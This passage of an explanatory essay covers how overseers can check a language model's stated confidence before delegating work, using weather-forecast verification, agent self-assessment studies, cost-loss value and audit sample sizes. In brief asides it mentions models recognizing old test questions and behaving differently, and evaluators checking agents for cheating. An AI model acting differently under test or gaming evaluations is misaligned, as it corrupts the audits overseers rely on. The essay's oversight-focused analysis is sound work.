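An update that looks like a modest improvement on an accuracy test could make the old correction wrong. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions and found that ECE was lowest early in training. Further training raised accuracy only slightly and made calibration substantially worse.

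Two versions of a model can judge the same material very differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had versions of Claude rate 24 research papers for acceptance. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. In this comparison and a similar one of Gemini models, the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 percentage points across changes of prompt and software. The models were rating papers rather than stating confidence in answers, but a user who had learned how to interpret a high rating from the older version could not have applied that knowledge to the newer one.

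Meteorologists had the same trouble whenever they replaced a forecasting model. They solved it with reforecasts, which are forecasts a model makes for past dates using only the data available at the time. In *Reforecasts*, Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006) used a 1998 version of the US global model to run 15 two-week forecasts from every day since 1979. A forecaster can then correct today's forecast by finding old forecasts that resemble it and checking what weather followed them. Hamill and colleagues found that this greatly improved forecast skill.

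But the long record applied only to the 1998 version, so users of the correction had to keep running an aging model. ECMWF avoids this by producing reforecasts for the past 20 years with each new version. According to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*, real-time forecasts and reforecasts with the latest version both began on May 13, 2026.

The equivalent for a language model is to keep a set of old questions and give them to every new version before relying on its confidence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping such an audit set and rerunning it whenever the provider, version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. If calibration gets materially worse, users should pause or go back to the earlier version. Both versions answer the same questions, so the comparison is paired and therefore more precise.

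A set of 1,500 questions would be enough to check the answers that Model B marks 95%. If 90% of those answers are right, it takes 900 of them to estimate that frequency with a standard error of one percentage point, and Model B gives that mark to 60% of its answers. Checking confidence near 99% takes more questions, because errors there are rare and a user may care about the difference between an error rate of one in a hundred and one in fifty.

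Testing an updated model on an old question set can show changes in the model but not in the questions. *RADE* (2026) therefore proposes testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one that reflects new conditions. It also measures the share of requests for which two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. That share can be zero even if answers given with 95% confidence are correct more or less often than before, so it doesn't replace a calibration check. Developers also can't easily predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general warning sign.

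Reforecasting is harder for language models than for weather models in one respect. The rain that fell in 1990 is the same whichever weather model someone runs, but a new language model writes new answers, which have to be graded. Grading takes little work for questions with short reference answers and much more for reports or computer programs. A model may also recognize the old questions as a test and act differently, which would make the results a less reliable guide to what to delegate.

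### Leaked questions and late outcomes

The greatest weakness of an old question set is that a new model may have seen the answers in training. Suppose a set contains 1,000 hard questions, and Model B answers 257 of them with 95% confidence but gets only 77 (30%) right. The set also contains 200 questions whose answers the model has memorized and gives with 95% confidence. Over the whole set, 277 of the 457 answers given with 95% confidence are right, so the model's accuracy at that confidence level appears to be 61%. Leaked questions raise the measured accuracy and can also inflate RES, as easy questions in a mixed pool can.

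Weather forecasters now face this problem too, because some of their models learn from past weather and can't be fairly tested on it. The forecasting company Salient Predictions trained one such model on data from 1979 to 2019, and the company's *Reforecasts* lists only 2020 to 2025 as the main test period, because those years were not in the training data. Language model developers can likewise test a model with questions about events that happened after its training data ends. Keeping questions private also helps, but sending them to a commercial model discloses them to its provider.

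Recent questions are less likely to have leaked into the model's training data, but their outcomes may not be known yet. A forecast about next year's election can't be graded until the election is over, and a fault in a program may appear only after months of use. By then the provider may have replaced the model.

Outcomes that arrive early can also be misleading. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within a year, and 30 of them do happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 15 have happened, and the other 85 questions are still open because no one can record a "no" before the deadline. Every question settled so far has resolved "yes", so recalibrating on the settled questions would push the model's well-calibrated 30% forecasts toward 100%. Evaluators should wait until the deadline has passed and then score all the questions that share it, including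 those settled early.

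## How well agents predict success on whole tasks

So far, the event being forecast has mostly been a correct answer to a single question. Developers also use language models as agents, which work through a task in many steps by reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. The event is then the success of the whole task, and a developer can ask the agent for its probability before, during or after the work. An early estimate could help the developer avoid an attempt that is likely to fail, and a late one could help them decide which finished work to check.

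### Task length as a forecast

A developer can forecast success from the length of a task without asking the agent anything. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, and fits a curve for each agent:

P = σ(a − b ln t)

Here t is the human time, P is the probability that the agent completes the task, and a and b are constants. The agent's time horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%. If the horizon is two hours and b is 1, P is 80% for a half-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

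Horizons have grown so quickly that METR is running short of tasks long enough to measure them. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The curve can be verified like any other forecast. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted it for 26 AI systems and found that a more flexible curve, nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, scored better on several proper scoring rules.

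Task length still leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time overall, UNC is 0.25, and the mixed third accounts for at most 0.083 of that. A forecaster who could tell the three kinds of task apart in advance would therefore have a skill score of at least 0.67. That figure is somewhat too high, because METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs 53% of the time. But the results suggest that a good forecast is possible before the agent starts work.

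Finding out whether such forecasts are good takes a lot of work. METR needs about 1,000 runs per model, and with repairs and checks for cheating, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The base rate of success also depends on task length. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. Pooling short and long tasks will therefore produce the island effect again.

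### A hundred software repairs

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines in about four files. Three models attempted each task, in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success. Before the work, this agent could read the project's files but not run or change any code. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. In a second kind of review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In this table, the last column is the Brier score of always stating the model's true success rate:

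| | Success rate | Average estimate | AUROC | Brier score | Score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, before | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, review | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, bug-finding | 35% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, review | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
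| Gemini 3 Pro, bug-finding | 22% | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, review | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, bug-finding | 27% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

In all nine rows, the Brier score is worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the success rate. It is also worse than 0.25, the score for stating 50% on every task, which doesn't require knowing the success rate in advance.

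For all three models, the estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews, even though the reviewer had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The evidence for a difference is weak because the 95% intervals overlap. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 in review. For Claude, they were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The three models also attempted the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate experiments would be. Narrowing the intervals to about 0.03 on either side would take about 1,600 tasks.

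Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before starting work, all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Lower estimates or better ones

The bug-finding prompt reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for every model, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviewer may have found real faults, which would raise resolution. Or it may have lowered its confidence in every patch, which improves reliability when most patches fail but adds no information.

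To distinguish them, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed:

| | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered all estimates about equally. Platt scaling the estimates from ordinary reviews does this better and with less computation, giving an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. On 100 fresh tasks, chance alone would usually produce an error larger than 0.01, so the researchers probably fitted and tested the scaling on the same tasks. The rescaled estimates would also help little in choosing which patches to check. Their AUROC is 0.58, so most of them must lie close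 to 35%, varying little from task to task, much like Model A's constant forecast of 70%.

For the other two models, estimates fell further on failing patches than on passing ones, as one would expect if the reviewer had found real faults, but neither model's difference is statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a failing patch, a one-line change that added a field to a library catalogue's search. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results. Bug-finding cost $0.52 per patch, against $0.23 for ordinary review.

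Yates's decomposition attributes most or all of each model's improvement to lower estimates in general. GPT-5.2-Codex's Brier score fell by 0.09, and its squared bias (average estimate minus success rate, squared) fell by 0.08. Claude's score fell by 0.10 and its squared bias by 0.08. For Gemini, both fell by 0.14. Gemini's estimates separated working from failing patches better, but they also became more scattered, and the two effects roughly canceled.

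A method can improve ranking while making the scale worse. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the estimates made before and after the work, GPT-5.2-Codex had its best AUROC, 0.68, and its worst Brier score, 0.41. A developer with enough graded tasks might still prefer this method, since recalibration could correct the scale. However, 0.68 was the best result from six methods on 100 tasks, so it is probably partly luck.

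### When failure costs money

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had a much larger sample because they started with single-step tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python problems, and warned them that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model overestimated its success rate, though most had an AUROC above 0.5. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the other two families showed no such trend. They switched off hidden reasoning, which would have let a model solve the problem before predicting whether it could.

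In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one after another. A correct program earned a dollar, a wrong one lost a dollar, and the model could decline. It saw the results of its earlier attempts before each new offer. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, which makes the expected profit per offer, in dollars:

profit = ½ × (share of solvable problems accepted − share of unsolvable problems accepted)

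A model that accepts every offer or declines every offer earns nothing on average. One that accepts 70% of the solvable problems and 30% of the others earns 20 cents per offer, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting most offers and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Declining offers at random would not have raised its profit, so Sonnet must have had some useful information from the start but accepted too many offers to benefit from it. All the models still stated an average chance of success above 50% after failing about half the time.

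Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, because they usually accepted offers above some threshold and declined those below it. The models gave the probability and the decision in the same short reply, which makes this consistency less surprising. Each problem was also one that either all the tested models had solved or all had failed, with small adjustments for two later models. A model could therefore do well by knowing what is hard for language models in general, so the experiment can't show whether a model knows its own particular limits.

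### Confidence during the work

An agent's estimates do not always improve as it works, even though it learns more about the task. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related but easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro, and asked for a probability of success after every command. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which raised AUROC at first, but later rose gradually on the tasks they failed too, which lowered it again. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the rest.

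Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence, but no clear gain in information:

| | Average estimate, ¼ of the way | Average estimate, ¾ of the way | AUROC, ¼ | AUROC, ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate approached its success rate of 35%, but its AUROC didn't change, so it got no better at distinguishing its failures from its successes. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on tasks it solved and by 38 on tasks it failed, although they should have fallen more on the failures. The two studies' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to judge a partial record and mentioned signs of confusion in its prompt.

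Pooling estimates from every step of a task can also make an agent's confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose that successful runs end within 10 steps, failed runs continue to a limit of 50, and confidence falls a little with every step. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the agent can't tell a run that will succeed from one that will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that this matters in practice. Hathidara trained a small Qwen model to state the probability of eventual success at each step of three kinds of text-based task. Training raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86.

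After a correction for both, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so the model had learned to predict success to some extent. Further tests compared several attempts at the same task. From its first step, the model could recognize which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling successful attempts at a task from failed ones. Xi and colleagues' probe had the same weakness on trivia questions.

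Long research tasks pose another problem, because an agent's early doubt may concern an approach it later drops. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents often abandoned one line of search for another, and several measures of uncertainty taken before a run ended had limited use for predicting failure.

### Tests that agents run themselves

Coding agents can also run tests on their own work, and a passing test is a kind of forecast. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the agent's first passing test. At that point, 72% of patches were right when the agent had run the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 60% when it had run only a script of its own.

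These figures don't show how much information a passing test added, because agents may pass their tests more often on easy tasks. *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents build software in stages, allows a fairer comparison. Within groups of attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of those that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with a failing one. If passing and failing self-tests were equally common, this difference would give a RES of about 0.0006, compared with a UNC of 0.25. Agents can test the right feature but check for the wrong result.

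A patch may have many requirements, and it fails if the agent misses any of them. If there are ten, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, the patch has only about a 60% chance of succeeding. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports much lower Brier scores when models rate one disputed requirement instead of the whole patch. Part of that improvement may come from a lower UNC, because a single requirement is probably met more often than a whole patch succeeds.

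### Later agents and other signals

Newer models still tend to be too optimistic. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, they generally expected to complete nearly everything. All eight judged their success more accurately afterward, but their estimates were still too high on average. This is consistent with Kaddour and colleagues' results, because judgments can get closer to the truth on average without ranking attempts any better. Agents can be too pessimistic about time, however. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 how long tasks would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long.

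Signals that don't depend on the agent's own account have done better. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted success from the internal activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The published Brier scores and success rates imply skill scores of 0.27 for command-line tasks, 0.30 for database queries and 0.14 for Python, compared with 0.04 or less for recalibrated token probabilities.

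A developer without access to activations can train a small model on the agent's output to predict failure. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), such a model had an AUROC of 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence. On a separate set of coding tasks, its skill score was 0.215.

Past results can also help predict success. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from a record of earlier tasks. On AppWorld, a set of tasks carried out through everyday apps, failed attempts often show no obvious errors. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72 there across four models. Estimates based on the record reached 0.86, and their AUROC improved as the record grew.

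## Using verified confidence to decide what to delegate

Whether an overseer should check a model's answer depends on the chance that it is wrong, the cost of checking, and the harm an uncaught error would do. A good forecast can still be of little use, such as a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, an example from a verification guide by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center. Meteorologists measure usefulness with the cost–loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Anders Ångström in 1922.

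### When a check is worth its cost

In the original model, a road authority can grit a road at cost C, or do nothing and lose L if ice forms. For a language model, C is the cost of a check that catches and corrects any error, and L is the cost of an error that nobody catches. If an answer has probability q of being wrong, accepting it costs qL on average. The overseer should therefore check it whenever

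q > C/L

Suppose missing an error is five times as bad as doing a check. The overseer should then check answers with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, which means accepting an answer with a 10% chance and checking one with a 60% chance.

Relative value shows how much of the possible saving a forecast delivers:

V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect)

Each E is a total cost. E_base is the cost of checking every answer or of checking none, whichever is lower. This is the best an overseer can do knowing only the overall error rate. E_perfect is the cost of checking only the wrong answers. V is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that save nothing relative to E_base, and negative for forecasts that raise the total cost above E_base.

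Model B's 1,000 answers include 300 errors, 60 of them among the 600 answers marked 95% and 240 among the 400 marked 60%. If C is 1 and L is 5, an overseer who accepts the answers marked 95% and checks the rest pays 400 for the checks and 60 × 5 = 300 for the missed errors, or 700 in all. Checking everything would cost 1,000 and perfect knowledge 300, so V is 300/700, or 0.43. The result changes with the cost of a missed error:

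| L | Threshold | Cost, stated confidence | V | Cost, recalibrated | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 600 | 0 | 520 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 20% | 700 | 0.43 | 700 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 6.7% | 1,300 | −0.43 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 25 | 4% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

At L = 15, an overseer who believes the stated 95% confidence accepts the answer, because a 5% chance of error is below the 6.7% threshold for checking. The true chance of error is 10%, so the overseer should have checked. Trusting the model leads to a total loss of 1,300, which is 300 more than checking everything, and recalibration prevents this extra loss.

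Miscalibration changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the stated chance of error and the true one. For Model B, the ranges are 5% to 10% and 40% to 60%. At L = 5 the threshold is in neither range, so the overconfidence doesn't change the decision.

Recalibration removes the loss at L = 15, but the overseer still has to check everything, because even Model B's better group contains too many errors. Delegating more requires more resolution. Suppose repeated sampling splits the 600 answers marked 95% into 400 with consistent replies, of which 392 are right, and 200 with inconsistent replies, of which 148 are right. Only 2% of the first group are wrong, so the overseer can accept all 400. The total cost is then 600 + 8 × 15 = 720, and V is 0.40.

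That split raises RES only from 0.060 to 0.068. Splitting the answers marked 60%, as in an earlier example, raised it more, to 0.076, but an overseer wouldn't release either new group at L = 15 because at least 40% of the answers in each are wrong. When errors do serious harm, an overseer needs resolution among the most confident answers, and the overall RES doesn't show where on the confidence scale the resolution is.

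Richardson also allows for protection that only partly works. If a check catches a share d of errors, the threshold becomes C/(dL). If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the threshold at L = 5 rises from 20% to 40%. Fewer answers are then worth checking, although the accepted answers are no safer than before. Overseers who especially dislike large losses should check at lower error probabilities than the formula gives.

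### Skill scores and value

Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier skill score is itself a measure of value. Imagine many overseers whose ratios C/L are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer with a stated chance of error p and a true chance q. Overseers with ratios below p check the answer, and the others accept it. Averaged over all the ratios, and measured in units of L, the cost is

p²/2 + (1 − p)q = ½(p − q)² + ½q(1 − q) + ½q

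The first two terms add up to half the expected Brier score, and the last is the cost with perfect knowledge. If the model always stated the base rate, the cost would be half of UNC plus the same last term. The overseers' total saving, as a share of the largest possible saving, is therefore (UNC − BS)/UNC, which is the Brier skill score. For Model B it is 20%, or 29% after recalibration.

This quantity is an average of V over all ratios that gives more weight to ratios where more money is at stake. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes it simply as the average value over all ratios. The unweighted average of V for the recalibrated Model B is only 0.18.

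Real ratios are spread unevenly. Richardson lists estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for protecting drying raisins, and 0.01 to 0.12 for setting an aircraft's fuel load. If the harm from a missed error is similarly large compared with the effort of a check, most overseers will have low ratios. Below a ratio of 0.10, Model B has no value even after recalibration, despite its respectable skill score.

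A forecast can also be useful despite a low skill score. Richardson gives the example of five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, but users with a ratio near 2% got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. Similarly, the stated confidence of a model that is nearly always right might have a low skill score but still help an overseer find the model's few errors. Overseers should calculate V at their own ratio instead of relying on an average.

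This is also a reason to prefer models that state a probability over models that decide when to abstain, which apply one threshold to every user. In another of Richardson's examples, a yes-or-no rain forecast had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.6, while probabilities helped a much wider range of users because each could choose a threshold.

### Risk and coverage

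An overseer who can't estimate L may prefer to set a limit on errors. Accepting only answers above a confidence threshold is called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to classify.

Two numbers describe each threshold. Coverage, in this context, is the share of answers that the overseer accepts, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. Model B has a risk of 10% at 60% coverage and 30% at full coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. Compared with checking all N answers, the saving is

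N × coverage × (C − risk × L)

At L = 5 and 60% coverage, this is 1,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 300, as before. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to score models that may decline to answer.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that a smaller area means lower risk across coverage levels. But a more accurate model can have a smaller area even if its confidence is less informative, and the area averages over coverage levels that a particular overseer would never use. The coverage available at the overseer's own error limit is a more useful measure.

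This coverage can vary widely between confidence signals. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared average token probability with a second step in which the model judged its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer 0.9% of the questions within a 10% error limit using token probability, and 46.3% using the self-check. The difference was smaller at 80% coverage, where the self-check reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%.

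On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the self-check did worse than the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens, a simpler score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* warns that a self-check can do harm if it gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

### From a past record to a guarantee

A threshold chosen because it did well on past answers will usually do somewhat worse on new ones, since it was partly lucky. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a way to allow for this. It works with any confidence signal, reliable or not:

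1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the threshold rises. For example, the loss is 1 if the overseer accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise.
2. For each threshold, add up the losses on n graded answers, add 1, and divide by n + 1.
3. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most α, the chosen limit.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next answer. The method guarantees that the expected loss on that answer is at most α.

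If an overseer accepts Model B's answers marked 95%, the calculation gives (60 + 1)/1,001, or 6.1%. That satisfies a limit of 7%, but with a limit of 5% the overseer would have to check everything.

The 7% applies to missed errors as a share of all answers. An overseer usually wants to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is 10% here. Raising the threshold can increase this rate as well as reduce it, because the newly excluded answers may be mostly right. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly when the error rate can move in either direction.

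Angelopoulos proves a weaker guarantee for this case. If the overseer uses the lowest threshold that keeps the past error rate within α, the error rate among accepted answers is at most

α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1)

K measures stability as the largest number of places the threshold moves, in the list of answers sorted by confidence, when one graded answer is removed. If α is 5%, n is 999 and K averages 5, the limit rises from 5% to about 6%. K should be small when confidence ranks answers well, so resolution helps here too.

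Another method, used in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), accepts as many answers as possible while keeping an upper confidence bound on their error rate within a set limit. Model B made 60 errors in 600 answers, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 12%, so it meets a limit of 15% but not one of 10%. If the overseer tries many thresholds, one is more likely to pass by chance, so the overseer must also make the test stricter.

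Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, include such a correction. They study systems in which one program proposes an answer, another scores it, and the first may revise it over several rounds. Before deployment, experts judge the answers the system would release under different rules, each of which sets a score threshold and a maximum number of rounds. A statistical test then identifies the rules whose error rates are convincingly below the permitted rate, and the organization uses the one that releases the most answers.

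Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. As the expert judgments accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, while about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The organization could delegate more because it had more evidence about the system, not because the system had changed. Simple rules that released an answer after consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

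All these guarantees assume that the graded answers and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this assumption, and calibration often fails on new questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of question groups shifted.

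Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced violations to zero in 500 trials for two models on ARC-Challenge, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Even then, the guarantee applies to an average over many answers, so any particular answer can still be wrong.

### How many audits it takes

Ruling out a high error rate takes few audits, but ruling out a low one takes many. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − ε)ⁿ. An overseer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below ε needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

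n ≥ ln(20)/ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ 3/ε

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) apply the same formula to drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. They caution against concluding from a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed, if none finds an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
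| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These are minimum figures. If one of the audited cases is wrong, bounding the error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases. Testing ten release rules at once takes about 5,300 error-free cases per rule, by the formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026). If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the required number of cases doubles. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies this correction when planning how many agent transcripts to review, and concludes that very low error rates are practically impossible to rule out without an extremely large sample.

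A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 audits without an error. At 1 in 10,000, that chance rises to 74%.

The cost–loss model shows when such an audit is worthwhile. An overseer should accept answers if their error rate is below C/L, and establishing this takes about 3L/C audited answers at C each. The audit therefore costs about 3L, as much as three missed errors. Each answer released afterwards saves at most C, so the overseer must release at least another 3L/C answers to recover the cost. The audit can therefore be worthwhile for large volumes of similar work, but not for a few unusual decisions. The overseer may also have to repeat it when the provider changes the model.

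### Spot checks on accepted answers

Checking only the doubtful answers gives a biased record, so some of the accepted answers need random checks too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which concerns whether people still understand the research that AI does for them, recommends choosing a portion of audits at random so that trends remain meaningful. By its calculations, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of all cases fail, but a 16% chance if only 1% fail.

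*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of check. Its method audits every answer below a confidence threshold and a random share γ of those above it. If γ is 5%, each error found by a spot check counts as 20, because the spot checks will have missed about 19 similar errors. For Model B, the overseer would audit about 30 of the 600 accepted answers, find about three errors, and correctly estimate that there are 60.

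The threshold also adjusts itself. An error found above it raises the threshold, and an error found below it lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, the share of all errors that escape an audit approaches a chosen target α. The gap is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors

where η sets the size of the adjustments. The result requires no assumption about exchangeability and holds even if an adversary chooses the questions and the confidence scores. In experiments on labeling data, annotating text and screening harmful requests, the method kept errors under control with substantially less auditing than the alternatives.

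The guarantee depends on the number of errors, not the number of answers. With η = 0.01 and γ = 5%, it takes 12,000 errors to ensure that the escaping share is within one percentage point of the target. A model that errs once in a thousand answers would need 12 million answers to reach that number. This is a worst-case bound, but Gibbs and colleagues agree that the method may give only weak guarantees when errors are rare. The guarantee also assumes that auditors recognize every error they see.

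### Errors that come together

The audit figures hold only if errors are independent, but a language model can repeat one mistake across a whole batch of work. Suppose it occasionally misreads a date format and gets every record wrong that day. An overseer who audits 100 records on each of 30 days and finds no errors has effectively made 30 independent checks rather than 3,000. The overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.5% of days are bad. Spreading the same number of audits over more days would be more informative.

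Rare errors that cause very large losses are harder to detect. Suppose an ordinary error causes a loss of 5 and affects 10% of accepted answers, but one answer in 10,000 causes a loss of 100,000. Ordinary errors cause an average loss of 0.5 per answer, which is less than the cost of a check, but the rare errors add another 10. The overseer should therefore check every answer, yet an audit of 3,000 answers has a 74% chance of finding none of the rare errors. The Brier score wouldn't reveal them either, because it penalizes all wrong answers given with the same confidence equally.

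A few cases can greatly affect a measure of forecast quality. In *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, Mason examined 30 years of rainfall forecasts for Kalbarri in Western Australia. The correlation between forecast and observed rainfall was 0.39, but only 0.08 without the three wettest years.

An overseer can set L, the size of the possible loss, separately for each type of action instead of using one average. The model's confidence gives only the chance of error, so the overseer has to estimate the loss from other information, such as the amount of a payment or whether someone can reverse the action. If a mistake could be disastrous, limiting the model's permissions is more dependable than setting a high confidence threshold.

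### When nobody can judge the answer

Cho and Sun point out that checking a mathematical proof can require substantial mathematical work, and that a program can pass many tests and still fail in an untested case. If reviewers can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, an audit record shows only which answers they accepted.

Suppose half of a model's answers at some confidence level are right, and reviewers accept all of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The answers will appear right 90% of the time. A larger sample would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct it, and recalibrating on these reviews would fit the model's confidence to how often reviewers accept its answers rather than how often they are right.

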